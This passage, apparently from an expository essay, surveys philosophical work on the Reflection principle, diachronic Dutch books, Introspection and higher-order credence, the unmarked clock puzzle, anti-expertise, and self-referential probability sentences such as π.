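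Frank Arntzenius describes a variant in which you don't forget anything. Monks toss a fair coin and take you to the city of Shangri-La through the mountains if it lands heads, or by sea if tails. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with false memories of the mountains. You find yourself on the mountain path, so you know that the coin landed heads. Once you arrive, your memories will be accurate, but your credence that you came through the mountains will fall to one half because you won't be able to rule out that the monks planted those memories.

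### Van Fraassen's weaker principle and his defence

By 1995, van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest the case on Dutch books, which he thought might depend on an oversimplified model of how people make decisions. He also proposed a more general principle, that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may have later. This principle allows any credence between 0.3 and 0.8 in the committee example, but it still rules out the 6 p.m. weather forecast, because 50% is above the range's upper limit of 20%. It also covers people with vague opinions, such as someone who thinks rain is at least twice as likely as not but can't give an exact probability.

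This version allows for ordinary self-doubt. If the forecaster thinks she may become overconfident or underconfident, she has more possible later opinions, so her present credence can lie within a wider range.

Van Fraassen's principle covers the values that people put on bets as well as their credences, which makes it much stronger than it first appears. Suppose two bills depend on the same coalition deal, so that tomorrow a forecaster will give both of them 0.2 or both of them 0.8. Today she gives the first bill 0.3 and the second 0.7, and both numbers are between 0.2 and 0.8. But today she will pay 40 cents to swap a ticket that pays $1 if the first bill passes for a similar ticket on the second, and tomorrow she will swap back for nothing. Her value for the swap today is outside the range of values she could give it tomorrow, since she will value it at zero whether the bills are at 0.2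 or 0.8.

Van Fraassen uses the same reasoning to recover Reflection in full for anyone who has exact credences and knows what they are. Suppose a called-off ticket on the bill costs $0.80 and stands only if her later credence in the bill is 0.8. She is sure to consider that price fair later, because either her credence will be 0.8 or she will get a refund. She must therefore consider it fair now, so her present credence in the bill, given a later credence of 0.8, must be 0.8.

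Weakening the principle doesn't help with LSQ either. If you are certain that your later credence will be 0.99, the range of your possible later credences contains only 0.99. Van Fraassen therefore defends Reflection against these cases by asking what counts as a person's own later opinion. Reflection doesn't apply to times when you will be dead or in a coma, because you will have no opinions then. He thinks the same is true of someone repeating what a hypnotist has planted, since those words don't express a view the speaker has formed.

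He argues that where you will still be in control, you owe yourself a commitment to change your mind only for good reasons. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, and who will have that deficiency for the next five years. She should say that, now that she has been warned, she will be careful not to treat a growing sympathy for materialism as a considered opinion, rather than simply predict that she will become a materialist. Similarly, people who predict rain from the pain of their chilblains wait for a stronger pain as the condition gets worse.

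In every counterexample, therefore, either the person will be in control and can correct for the influence, or she won't be in control and her later behaviour won't express an opinion. Van Fraassen admits that there are awkward cases in between, such as a diner who feels confident about driving home after wine and brandy. His treatment of forgetting is also strained. He says that a year from now you should have a definite opinion about how often you ate a certain food, but no opinion about any particular day. Yet if you thought you had eaten it about one day in ten, one in ten would be a sensible price for a bet on any given day.

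The defence also does little to help the editor. He will hear a number on Tuesday and must decide how to interpret it, whether or not it counts as the forecaster's opinion.

The total-probability rule still applies to the estimates you expect to give later. Van Fraassen points out that it leaves three coherent ways to treat them. You can trust them, as Reflection requires, or treat them as irrelevant to the event. You can also give them partial weight, as long as your credences in the event conditional on each possible later estimate average out to your present credence. He doubted this last option, but Briggs found a systematic way to do it.

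### When trust follows from the axioms

Briggs starts from conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. When you learn B and nothing more, your new credence in E should be your previous credence in E given B. Under Briggs's Qualified Reflection, you must obey Reflection if you are certain that you will update by this rule and that whatever you take as evidence will be true. The principle assumes that you know your present credences, that exactly one of your possible bodies of evidence will arrive, and that you can be certain that conditionalization is the right rule.

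Under these conditions, Reflection follows from the probability axioms. Suppose that only two possible headcounts would bring the forecaster's credence that the bill will pass to 0.8. One shows a narrow lead with the party leader's support, and the other shows a wide lead without it. If she learns only that her credence will be 0.8, she can infer that one of these headcounts will arrive, but not which. Her current credence in the bill passing is already 0.8 given either headcount, so it must also be 0.8 given only that one of the two will arrive.

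It isn't enough that she will in fact update correctly. If she suspects that she won't, Qualified Reflection doesn't apply to her. Her later credence may also change because she has thought for longer without learning any new fact, and conditionalization has no obvious place for that. (Logicians have proved a separate form of self-trust for reasoners with limited computing power.)

The drug, the forgotten dinner and Shangri-La all violate the conditions, so Briggs can reject Reflection's advice in those cases. She accepts it in another supposed counterexample, from Luc Bovens. A scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks that if the scientist expects those doubts to come from true evidence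 and sound reasoning, she should already share them. On the assumption that her credence will fall to 0.01 for such reasons, her credence now should also be 0.01.

Hardly anyone is certain of reasoning perfectly in the future, so Briggs adds a rule for everyone else. Suppose your later credence in E will be r. By your present lights, the evidence you will have by then may support a lower number. The difference is the distortion, and D is the distortion you expect on average, given that your credence will be r. Briggs's Distorted Reflection then says

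P(E given that your later credence is r) = r − D

If you expect to be too pessimistic, D is negative and you adjust upwards. The formula follows from the probability axioms alone, so you can't use it to find out how biased you are. It breaks a difficult question into parts that may be easier to estimate, much as Bayes' rule does.

Briggs applies it to an example from Patrick Maher. Your friend Persi, a magician, is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and otherwise he will guess. He is so persuasive that if he says "heads", you will believe him completely. Out of 100 times he says "heads", he would know the result 90 times, guess correctly 5 times and guess wrongly 5 times. Your credence will be 1 when your evidence supports only 0.95, so D is 0.05. Before he speaks, you should therefore give heads a probability of 0.95 on the assumption that you will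 later be certain of it.

The result is the same if Persi talks faster when he is guessing and you don't account for it. On one occasion in ten, your evidence will support 0.5 but you will be certain, which is 0.5 too confident. On the other nine, your certainty will be justified. The expected distortion is again 0.05.

With LSQ, your later belief is no evidence about whether you can fly. D is therefore the whole distance between 0.99 and your present credence, which you keep. Briggs also considers a version in which something could justify the belief, such as God descending from the clouds to tell you that you can fly. Suppose this announcement and your taking LSQ are independent, and each has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Either would leave you with a credence of 0.99 that you can fly, and otherwise your credence would be 0.001. If you learned that your credence was going to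 be 0.99, the two explanations would be about equally likely. Under Briggs's formula, your credence that you can fly should then be about 0.50.

D can also be zero for someone who expects to make mistakes. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock described a character, Rational Joe, who thinks he is as likely to overrate his evidence as to underrate it. His expected errors cancel out, so he obeys Reflection.

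### What the sure loss reveals

If coherence doesn't require Reflection, something must be wrong with the Dutch book that seemed to show it does. Briggs argues that some Dutch books reveal incoherence, while others reveal only self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be incoherent. The beliefs that it is raining and that it isn't can't both be true in any possible world, but a person who thinks "I believe both of those things" may well be right about herself, even though she must then be wrong about the weather.

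Briggs tells the two kinds of Dutch book apart by holding fixed the bets a person actually makes and asking how they would pay out in every possible world, including worlds where the person has different credences. If the bettor loses in all of them, the bets reveal incoherence. By this test, the earlier Dutch book with a sure loss of 13.5 cents reveals incoherence.

The two-day book doesn't meet this test. Suppose her Tuesday credence is 0.5. She has then made only the two Monday trades, and she is 10 cents down. If her credence had been 0.8 and the bill had failed, those same trades would have left her 70 cents up, because she would have kept the 60 cents she received for the called-off ticket and gained 10 cents on the side bet. She would also have made a losing trade on Tuesday in that case, but the test counts only the trades she makes in the actual world. Briggs concludes that the book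 reveals self-doubt, which can be entirely appropriate in someone who expects lobbyists to sway her. The corresponding book against a person who doesn't conditionalize does reveal incoherence, provided that the person can't be mistaken about her evidence.

*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, reaches the same verdict on Reflection through a different test. Borrowing from the standard definition of logical inconsistency, Mahtani says that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it would lose money under any interpretation of the claims involved. The bets of the colleague who paid $105 for two tickets meet this condition, because exactly one ticket pays out whatever "the bill passes" means. The Dutch book for Reflection does not meet it, because the bookmaker has to make his Tuesday trade exactly when "my later credence is 0.8" is true, so the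 loss depends on what that claim means. Mahtani leaves open whether conditionalization has a successful Dutch book.

Michael Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, agrees with her conclusion but rejects the argument for it. He says that bettors bet on a particular claim, and that if the words had meant something else, it would have been a different bet. His own objection is that the bookmaker needs infallible access to the forecaster's credence on Tuesday. If her credence is 0.8 but the bookmaker thinks it is 0.7, he won't offer the Tuesday trade. If the bill then fails, she makes 70 cents.

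A defender of the Dutch book argument could reply that the forecaster knows her own credence, so the bookmaker may fairly know it too. Rescorla thinks that people don't always know their own credences and that rationality doesn't require them to. He argues that without assuming such perfect access, no one can guarantee a profit from a person who violates Reflection but obeys the probability axioms and conditionalizes. A person who follows some other updating rule is still open to a sure loss.

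The three philosophers disagree about what makes a Dutch book a sign of incoherence, but none thinks this one shows that Reflection is a rule of coherence. Mistakes by the bookmaker are less of an obstacle, however, if the forecaster publishes a number on Tuesday and promises to trade at it, because he can then base all three trades on her report. Suppose that on Monday she gives the event a probability of only 0.6 if her Tuesday report is 80%, but she will still buy tickets at 80 cents. He can again count on his 10 cents. To stop him, she should correct the Tuesday price or refuse to trade at it; she has no reason to raise her Monday figure of 0.6.

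### Correcting for a biased report

The editor will hear the forecaster's report rather than her credence, so on Monday he needs to know P(E given "I will report r"). The forecaster should set this equal to r if she expects no net distortion in a credence of r, she will state her credence as it is, and stating it won't affect the bill. She must also condition only on reporting r. If she also conditions on having lunch with a lobbyist before she reports, she may need a different number.

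When she expects a biased report, she has to work out how each possible report could come about. Suppose her credence on Tuesday is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, and she trusts it. A producer will toss a coin to decide whether she gives her forecast on television or to the editor by phone. On the phone she reports what she believes, but on television she always adds 20 points. The coin has nothing to do with the bill, so the four combinations of credence and setting are equally likely:

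| Her report | How it comes about | Chance | Expected distortion | P(E given the report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | credence 0.5, phone | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70% | credence 0.7, phone, or credence 0.5, television | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 90% | credence 0.7, television | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Her present credence should be 0.60, although her average report will be 70%.

She adds 10 points on average, but subtracting 10 from every report would not correct them all. The three reports would become 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. Weighted by their chances, these also average 0.60, so checking the total-probability rule would not reveal that the first and last are wrong. She reports 50% only on the phone, where she doesn't exaggerate, so that report needs no correction. She reports 90% only on television, where she adds the full 20 points, so all 20 should be subtracted. The right correction depends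 on how likely she is to have given that report on television.

The correction changes again if the editor knows where she gave her estimate. If he sees her say "70%" on television, he should give the bill a probability of 0.50, and if she says it to him on the phone, he should give it 0.70. The 0.60 in the table is right only for someone who doesn't know where she said it.

If she can remember her habit on Tuesday, she should stop adding the 20 points. Her report will then equal her credence, and the editor can use it without adjustment. She has to tell him that she has stopped, because otherwise he may correct a number she has already corrected.

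If she doesn't know why her reports are biased, she can look at past weeks. Suppose 70% of bills passed in the weeks when she reported 90%, and this week is similar. Then her probability that the bill will pass, given that she will report 90%, should be 0.70. She needs to check each level of report separately, because using her average error over all weeks would lead her back to subtracting 10 points from every report.

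Sometimes the later report will carry no information about the event, as when LSQ alone causes the belief she reports. Then P(E given "I will report r") equals her present P(E), whatever r is. Ulysses prepared for a case like this by having himself tied to the mast, so that his later beliefs about the rocks could not affect where the ship went.

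## Must a predictor know what it now believes?

Trusting an estimate is different from knowing what it is. On Monday the forecaster may know exactly what probability she gives the bill and still distrust the probability she will give it on Tuesday. She may also trust her present judgement completely but be unable to say whether she gives the bill a 55% or a 65% chance.

Introspection is the requirement that she can say. For every claim E and every number t,

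if P(E) = t, then P(P(E) = t) = 1

The inner "P(E) = t" is a claim about the forecaster, and the outer P is her credence in that claim. If her credence in the bill passing is 0.6, Introspection requires her to be certain that it is 0.6.

Reflection has a same-time version, which concerns present credences instead of later ones:

P(E given that my credence in E is now r) = r

William Talbott, who used the forgotten spaghetti dinner against Reflection, calls the same-time version uncontroversial. It leaves no time for a drug or a memory lapse to intervene, and it is trivially true for anyone who satisfies Introspection. If such a forecaster's credence is 0.6, she is certain that it is, so supposing it leaves her credence at 0.6. For any other value of r, the supposition has probability zero and the conditional probability is undefined.

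A forecaster who is unsure of her own credences has no such guarantee.

### Probabilities about probabilities

Gaifman (2016) models this kind of uncertainty in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, a reprint of work from the 1980s. In the model, an agent spreads her probability over a set of possible worlds, and an expert has a separate probability function that can differ from world to world. The claim "the expert gives E a probability between 0.6 and 0.7" is true in some worlds and false in others, so the agent can assign a probability to it, just as she can to rain. The expert could be another person or the agent herself at a better-informed time.

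Gaifman's main condition is that the agent defers to the expert. If she supposes that the expert's probability for E lies in some range, her probability for E must lie in that range too.

An agent can defer to an expert in this way only if the expert is certain of its own probabilities. Let c be a complete set of probabilities that the expert might have, and let K be the claim that the expert has exactly those. An agent who defers to the whole set has P(E given K) = c(E) for every claim E. If E is K itself, the left side is the probability of K given K, which is 1, so c(K) must also be 1.

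If the expert is the agent's own present self, the condition becomes same-time Reflection. The argument then shows that an agent who obeys it for all her credences together must satisfy Introspection, provided she hasn't ruled out the credences she actually has. Same-time Reflection is therefore no less controversial than Introspection.

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, use possible worlds in the same way but don't require deference. In their main example, an agent knows that a fair coin will be tossed. If it lands heads, she will learn this and become certain of it. If it lands tails, she will learn nothing and her credence in heads will stay at 0.5.

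| World | Her later credence in heads | Her later credence in tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, her credence in heads is 0.5, but her expected later credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so she violates Reflection.

She could avoid this if, after tails, she noticed that she was unsure and inferred that the coin hadn't landed heads. But she doesn't know that she is unsure. In the tails world she gives a 50% chance to being in the heads world, where she is certain of heads, so she is 50% confident that she is certain. Same-time Reflection also fails. Her credence in heads is 0.5 only if the coin landed tails, so conditional on her having that credence, her credence in heads is 0 rather than 0.5.

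### Can a bookmaker exploit someone who doesn't know her own credences?

The Dutch book for Reflection over time relied on a bookmaker who could respond to the forecaster's later credence. Zollman and Dorst vary how much the bookmaker can learn from the forecaster's behaviour. They compare the agent above, whom they call non-introspective, with an "unstable" agent who always knows her own credences.

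The unstable agent will also become certain of heads if the coin lands heads and stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. To represent her knowledge of her own probabilities, the model needs a third world, in which the coin lands heads but she remains unsure. Before the toss she gives this world a probability of zero. After tails she knows that she is unsure, so the only heads world still possible for her is the one she had ruled out. She now gives that world 0.5, although she has learned nothing that counts against ruling it out.

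In the "sportsbook" scenario, the agent posts her credences as prices and the bookmaker can buy or sell at those prices. Before the toss, he buys a $1 ticket on heads for 50 cents. If she later posts a price of $1, he does nothing and collects $1 on his ticket. If she posts 50 cents, he sells her two tickets on heads at that price, knowing that the coin landed tails. He makes 50 cents either way.

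Unlike the unstable agent, the non-introspective agent can avoid this. When she sees that she is about to post a price of 50 cents, she can reason as the bookmaker does, conclude that the coin landed tails, and change her price to zero.

In the "offered-bets" scenario, she posts no prices and only accepts or refuses what the bookmaker proposes. He buys ten tickets on heads for $5 before the toss, then offers to sell one back for 99 cents afterwards. If she accepts, the coin landed heads, and he keeps the other nine tickets and makes $4.99. If she refuses, it landed tails. He then offers her twenty tickets on heads for $10, a price she considers fair, and makes $5 overall. Here too the non-introspective agent can avoid the loss by learning from her refusal.

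The "fixed-option" scenario prevents anyone from learning in this way. The bookmaker must decide before the toss which bets he will offer on each day, though a bet can pay different amounts in different worlds. He can still guarantee that the unstable agent loses money. Before the toss, he offers a bet that pays her $2 after tails, costs her $1 if the coin lands heads and she becomes certain of it, and costs her $100 in the world she has ruled out. After the toss, he offers a bet that costs her $3 after tails, pays her $7 in the formerly ruled-out world, and pays nothing if she is certain of heads. She accepts both and loses at least $1 in every world.

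He can't do this to the non-introspective agent. In the heads world she is certain of heads, so she accepts a later bet only if it won't lose her money there. In the tails world she accepts a later bet only if it at least breaks even on average across the two worlds. So her average result across the two worlds from any later bet she accepts is at least zero. The same is true of any bet she accepts before the toss, so her total can't be negative in both worlds.

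| Scenario | Unstable agent | Non-introspective agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sportsbook | sure loss | sure loss, unless she learns from her own prices |
| Offered bets | sure loss | sure loss, unless she learns from her own choices |
| Fixed options | sure loss | no sure loss |

All three scenarios assume that the agent acts on her credences and that everyone, including her, knows this. Zollman and Dorst compare the assumption to giving her a perfectly reliable brain scanner, because she can find out what she thinks by acting in a way that reveals it. If she updates on what such an action reveals, her violation of Reflection disappears as soon as she takes it, but if she doesn't update, the bookmaker can exploit her. A bet she would accept in both worlds reveals nothing, so her violation can survive her accepting it.

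They leave open whether the fixed-option scenario is the right test of coherence, since it may deny the bookmaker information that the agent has. But they show that Reflection can be a poor guide for someone who can't learn from her own actions. She could obey it by ignoring the news when the coin lands heads and keeping her credence at 0.5 in both worlds. That would never improve her decisions and would sometimes make them worse. They say that an agent "values" her later credences if she would be at least as happy to make any decision later, using those credences, as to make it now. The non-introspective agent values her later credences without obeying Reflection, whereas for agents who know their own credences the two conditions are equivalent.

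### When stating a number doesn't settle what one thinks

The uncertainty lasts only if the link between credence and action is unreliable. Zollman and Dorst take two models of this unreliability from cognitive science. In the first, a person who consults her credence gets the right number plus a random error. In the second, she draws a few samples, each of which favours the claim with probability equal to her credence, and acts on the fraction that favour it.

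Suppose the forecaster thinks her credence in the bill is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. She draws five samples, and four favour the bill. This result is 3.375 times as likely if her credence is 0.6 as if it is 0.4, so her confidence that it is 0.6 should rise from 50% to about 77%, which still leaves her unsure what her credence is.

The same idea answers van Fraassen's complaint that it would be odd to say a claim is 40% likely and then add that you have no idea how likely you think it is. The remark is odd only if the speaker knows that "40%" expresses her credence. Someone can sensibly say that her best guess at her own credence is 40%, but that it might be 30% or 50%.

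Noise can also prevent a guaranteed Dutch book against someone who is incoherent. A person who gives 0.75 to heads and 0.75 to tails will sometimes refuse one of the bets that would exploit her, so nobody can guarantee a profit. Zollman and Dorst suggest testing the credences underneath the noise, but they leave open how much the bookmaker should know about those credences.

### The unmarked clock

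A person can be unsure what her credences ought to be, as well as what they are. In *Rational Reflection*, Christensen (2010) considers a principle on which her credence in E, given that the rational credence in E is r, should be r. In his example, Brayden, a Republican, has a credence of 0.7 that a Democrat will win the next presidential election. He then learns that he almost always overrates unpleasant possibilities and never underrates them. The principle sensibly implies that he should lower his credence.

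An example about a clock with no numbers poses a problem for this principle. Christensen adapts the example from Timothy Williamson, as does Elga (2013) in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*. The minute hand jumps from one minute to the next, and a viewer can see its position only to within one minute. If it points to 17, she should give about a third of her credence to each of 16, 17 and 18. The same holds for every minute on the clock, and she knows this.

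Elga's example uses the claim that the time is within a minute of 12:17, but the difficulty is sharper with the claim "the minute is even". When the hand is at 17, two of the three minutes she considers possible are even, so her rational credence in "even" is 2/3. When it is at 18, only one of the three is even, so her rational credence is 1/3. The rational credence in "even" is therefore 2/3 exactly when the minute is odd. If she supposes that 2/3 is the rational credence, her credence in "even" should be 0, but the deference principle requires it to be 2/3.

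Elga replaces the principle with one that he calls New Rational Reflection. Let c be a complete set of credences that might be ideal for her. Then

P(E given that c is ideal) = c(E given that c is ideal)

His explanation uses a panel of possible experts, one of whom, Sherlock, may be unsure who the true expert is. If you suppose that Sherlock is the true expert, you have information he lacks, so you shouldn't just copy his credences. You should ask what he would think if he had that information too.

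The two principles give different answers when the hand is at 17:

| Possible minute | Her credence in it | Ideal credence in "even" there | The same, given that those credences are ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 17 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 18 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 4/9 | 2/3 |

Plain deference requires her overall credence in "even" to be 4/9, which contradicts the 2/3 that her view of the clock supports. Elga's principle gives 2/3.

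It still implies that Brayden is irrational. If he learned that a lower credence was rational, he would learn about his bias, but a Democratic win would be no more likely. The clock viewer, however, learns where the hand is when she learns which credences are ideal.

The earlier proof about experts also applies to ideal credences, so one could keep plain deference by requiring rational people to be certain of what is rational. Elga finds this implausible because of cases like that of a pilot warned that thin air may soon impair his reasoning without his noticing. Even if the air stays normal and he reasons perfectly, he should have some doubt that he is reasoning perfectly.

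The claim that the viewer's credences are rational in the first place is the weaker point. McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that ideal agents can make random errors but not systematic ones, and that both Christensen and Elga ignore this. The parity variant gives the objection some force, because the viewer always thinks the wrong answer is more likely. A bookmaker can offer her a bet that pays $1 if the minute is even and costs her $1.50 if it is odd, and a second bet that swaps "even" and "odd". She accepts only the first at an odd minute and only the second at an even minute, so she loses $1.50 every time. The bookmaker doesn't need to see the clock or respond to her choices.

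This is a fixed-option book, so an agent who is unsure of her credences can still be vulnerable to such a book. The coin agent was safe because her later credences were worth having, whereas the clock viewer would bet better on parity without looking at the clock. In *Evidence*, Dorst (2020) proposes a principle called Trust and proves that it holds exactly when evidence is valuable for accuracy and decisions. Anyone who accepts Trust as a requirement of rationality must reject the viewer's credences, even though Elga's principle allows them.

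The viewer could also get out of this position by noticing which bet she accepts. If she knew that her credence in "even" was 2/3 and that she had responded rationally to the clock, she could infer that the minute was odd. She remains in this position only if she is unsure what her credence is or whether it is rational.

### Which rules survive

A predictor can have coherent probabilities for events and still be rightly unsure what number it would state. The total-probability rule applies despite this uncertainty, because it does not require the predictor to foresee its own answer.

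The rule that sampling makes q equal to p fails for the non-introspective agent. Suppose the coin has landed tails, and she answers whether it landed heads by sampling from her credence. She thinks there is a 50% chance that she is certain of heads and will say "heads", and a 50% chance that her credence is 0.5 and she will say it half the time. Her q is therefore 0.75, although her p is 0.5. Her probability of heads is 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, if she says "heads", and 0 if she says "tails". These numbers are coherent, since 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5. But her q is too high, because her credence is 0.5 and her actual chance of saying "heads" is therefore also 0.5.

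To be coherent, the editor also can't take her stated number at face value. If she states her credence exactly, she expects to say "100%" or "50%" with equal probability. The probability of heads is 1 given the first report and 0 given the second. When she says "50%", she honestly states what she thought, but anyone who knows how she forms her credences, including her, should then become certain of tails.

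## What if the question is about the very answer being given?

Suppose the editor asks the forecaster, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" and accepts only "yes" or "no". Either answer will be wrong. This is a diagonal question, one whose correct answer depends on the answer she gives. Some diagonal questions are harmless. If he asks whether she will answer "yes", she'll be right whichever answer she gives.

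The forecaster can have good probabilities here even though she has no good answer. Let E be the event that she answers "no", and Y the event that she answers "yes". Then r1 is 0 and r0 is 1, so the total-probability rule requires p = 1 − q. If she tosses a fair coin to choose her answer, she should set both p and q to 0.5.

Suppose she says "yes" when her credence in E is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise, and she knows both this rule and her credence. Then no credence in E is coherent. If her credence is above 0.5, she knows that she will say "yes", so her credence should be 0. If it is 0.5 or less, she knows that she will say "no", so it should be 1. She can avoid the problem by sampling her answer, because q then equals both p and 1 − p, so p and q are both 0.5. She can also avoid it by not knowing her own credence.

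### No correct number

The problem remains if the forecaster gives a number instead of a "yes" or "no". For example, let D be the event that the forecaster's report for D is below 0.5.

| Her report for D | Does D happen? | What she should have said | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | yes | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.49 | yes | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | no | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | no | 0 | 0.9 |

D is certain to happen if she reports a probability below 0.5, and impossible otherwise. Her best report is 0.5, which gives a Brier penalty of 0.25, but even then she knows as she reports it that D won't happen.

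Her credence can still be right. If she has decided to say 0.5, she can be sure that D won't happen and have a credence of 0. She just can't report that credence honestly. To close off this escape, philosophers use a sentence about credence itself, usually called π:

π: My credence in π is below 0.5.

Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, gives an everyday counterpart, adapted from Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is no good at acting. She will therefore get the promotion exactly if her credence that she will get it is below 0.5. (The harder question of what to report when a report changes an event comes later.)

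A rule against sentences like π would also rule out a lot of ordinary mathematics, because any language that can express basic arithmetic can refer to its own sentences by giving each one a code number. If the language also has a term for "the probability of the sentence with this code", then the diagonal lemma, a standard result, produces a sentence provably equivalent to "the probability of this sentence is below 0.5".

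### Believing oneself an anti-expert

Alice is an anti-expert about her promotion, because her opinion is on the wrong side whatever it is. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish news that one's judgement is unreliable, meaning that it doesn't track the truth well, from news that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to be wrong. They argue that the two call for very different responses, and that nobody can rationally believe herself to be an anti-expert. A geologist who learns that most of her firm opinions about rocks are false has a reason to change them, and the news no longer describes her once she has.

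A simple calculation supports this. The forecaster is an anti-expert about a bill if her credence that it will pass is on the wrong side of 0.5. Suppose she is coherent and knows that her credence is 0.7. She is on the wrong side only if the bill fails, and she gives that a probability of 0.3. The same reasoning works for any other credence, so she can never be more than 50% sure that she is on the wrong side. Egan and Elga prove bounds on how far someone can reasonably think herself mistaken about a whole subject.

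The calculation relies on Introspection as well as coherence. The viewer of the unmarked clock has coherent credences but doesn't know what they are, and she can be certain that she is an anti-expert about whether the minute is even. Ruling out that belief requires a further constraint on her credences, such as the principle Trust.

Bommarito (2010) also rejects the ban in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, describing cases in which real people become more rational by thinking of themselves as anti-experts. These cases don't refute Egan and Elga's argument if it concerns only ideally rational people who know their own minds, but that claim is much narrower than the title of their paper suggests.

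Alice could try refusing to believe what she has heard about her boss. Raleigh, in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, discusses this response using an example from Earl Conee. A neurologist has seen a device make people believe that their brains are in a certain state exactly when they aren't, and someone attaches it to her. Conee advised her to suspend judgement. But if she trusts the device and knows that she doesn't believe her brain is in that state, she can immediately infer that it is. Conee thought she could reasonably decline to draw the inference.

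Roy Sorensen objected in 1987 that this sets too low a standard of rationality. He thought she should instead deny that the device works on her, however strong the evidence. He compared the claim that it works on her to "It's raining and I don't believe that it's raining", which can be true, but not while the speaker believes it.

Raleigh replies that in some cases there is no evidence to deny. One is the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" picks out everything the thinker currently has in mind, including the thought itself. If she believes it, she is in that state and her belief is false. If she doesn't, she isn't in the state the belief would have been about, because that state includes the belief. One might doubt that a thought she hasn't formed picks out any definite state, but this doubt doesn't apply to π. Campbell-Moore points out that π's equivalence to a claim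 about one's own credence is a theorem of arithmetic, so Sorensen's response would mean refusing to believe a proof.

### Does π show that a rational person can be incoherent?

If a person is certain of the arithmetic, she can't satisfy both coherence and Introspection. Suppose her credence in π is 0.5 or more. By Introspection, she is certain that it is. But π is true only if her credence in it is below 0.5, so she is certain that π is false, and by coherence her credence in π is 0, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose her credence is below 0.5. By Introspection, she is certain of that too. Since π is true if her credence in it is below 0.5, coherence requires her credence in π to be 1, which again contradicts the supposition.

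In "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013), Michael Caie used this conflict to argue that it can be rational to have incoherent credences. The proof alone doesn't support that conclusion, because one can give up Introspection instead. If a person thinks there is a 60% chance that her credence in π is below 0.5, then her credence in π is 0.6, so π is false. Her credences are coherent, but she isn't sure whether her credence in π is below 0.5. We already had reasons to doubt Introspection from the clock and coin examples.

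Caie's other argument concerns accuracy. The usual accuracy argument compares two sets of credences in every possible world. Caie objected that with π, changing a credence can change which world is actual. He proposed scoring each set of credences only in the world where the person holds it. The table adds the Brier penalties for π and its negation.

| Credence in π | Credence in "not π" | Is π true? | Total penalty |
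|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | yes | 0.5202 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | no | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | no | 0.25 |

The two credences in the last row have the lowest penalty of any pair between 0 and 1, but they add up to 1.5. If accuracy matters in this way, the person should have incoherent credences.

Campbell-Moore replies that someone who gives up coherence to follow Caie's criterion may still violate Introspection. Take the sentence "My credence in this sentence is at most 0.5". The criterion recommends a credence of exactly 0.5, which makes the sentence true and gives a penalty of 0.25. Introspection would require this person to be certain that her credence is at most 0.5, and hence certain of the sentence, but she gives it only 0.5.

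The criterion gives stranger advice for other sentences. For "My credence in this sentence is between −0.25 and 0.5", it recommends a credence of −0.25 unless we forbid negative credences. It can also recommend 0.5 for π and 0 for "π or 0 = 1", although the two are logically equivalent.

The advice also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a sentence is true if the person's credence in it is at most 0.5, or if that credence is at most 0.6 and her credence in its negation is at least 0.2. Under the Brier score, she should give the sentence 0.6 and its negation 0.2, for a penalty of 0.20. If the penalty is the size of each error instead of its square, she should give them 0.5 and 0. In the usual accuracy argument, by contrast, a wide class of scoring rules lead to coherence.

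These results count against Caie's criterion but don't refute it, since someone prepared to accept incoherence might accept them too. Campbell-Moore says only that they make the ordinary accuracy criterion look more tenable. A more basic objection, which she takes from Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein, is that credences should fit the world, whereas Caie's criterion rewards a person for bringing about a world that is easy to fit. On their view, a person should judge possible credences by what is true given that person's current credences.

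That preserves the link between accuracy and truth, but it leaves her with no credence she can settle on. If her credence in π is 1/3, π is true, so a credence of 1 looks best. Once she moves to 1, π is false, so 0 looks best, and at 0, π is true again.

One way to stop this cycle is to give some self-referential sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single number, as Campbell-Moore (2015) does in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*. In the simplest version of her theory, π gets the whole range from 0 to 1, and that assignment is stable. She also restricts Introspection to claims about credence that are true in the theory. "My credence in π is below 0.5" is neither true nor false in the theory, so Introspection no longer applies to it. Some of the ordinary probability axioms no longer hold, because "π or not π" need not have probability 1.

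Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should suspend judgement about π. Suspending judgement cannot mean having a credence of 0.5 here, because π is false at that credence and she can work that out.

Betting losses don't settle the dispute. If the forecaster trades at her credences and gives π 0.7, she will pay 70 cents for a $1 ticket on a false sentence. If she gives it 0.3, she will sell a ticket on a true sentence for 30 cents and lose 70 cents. She loses at every credence, so the loss can't show that she chose the wrong one. The loss also fails Briggs's test for incoherence, because the ticket she bought for 70 cents would have won in a world where her credence was 0.3. Campbell-Moore concludes that she shouldn't bet at her credences in such a case.

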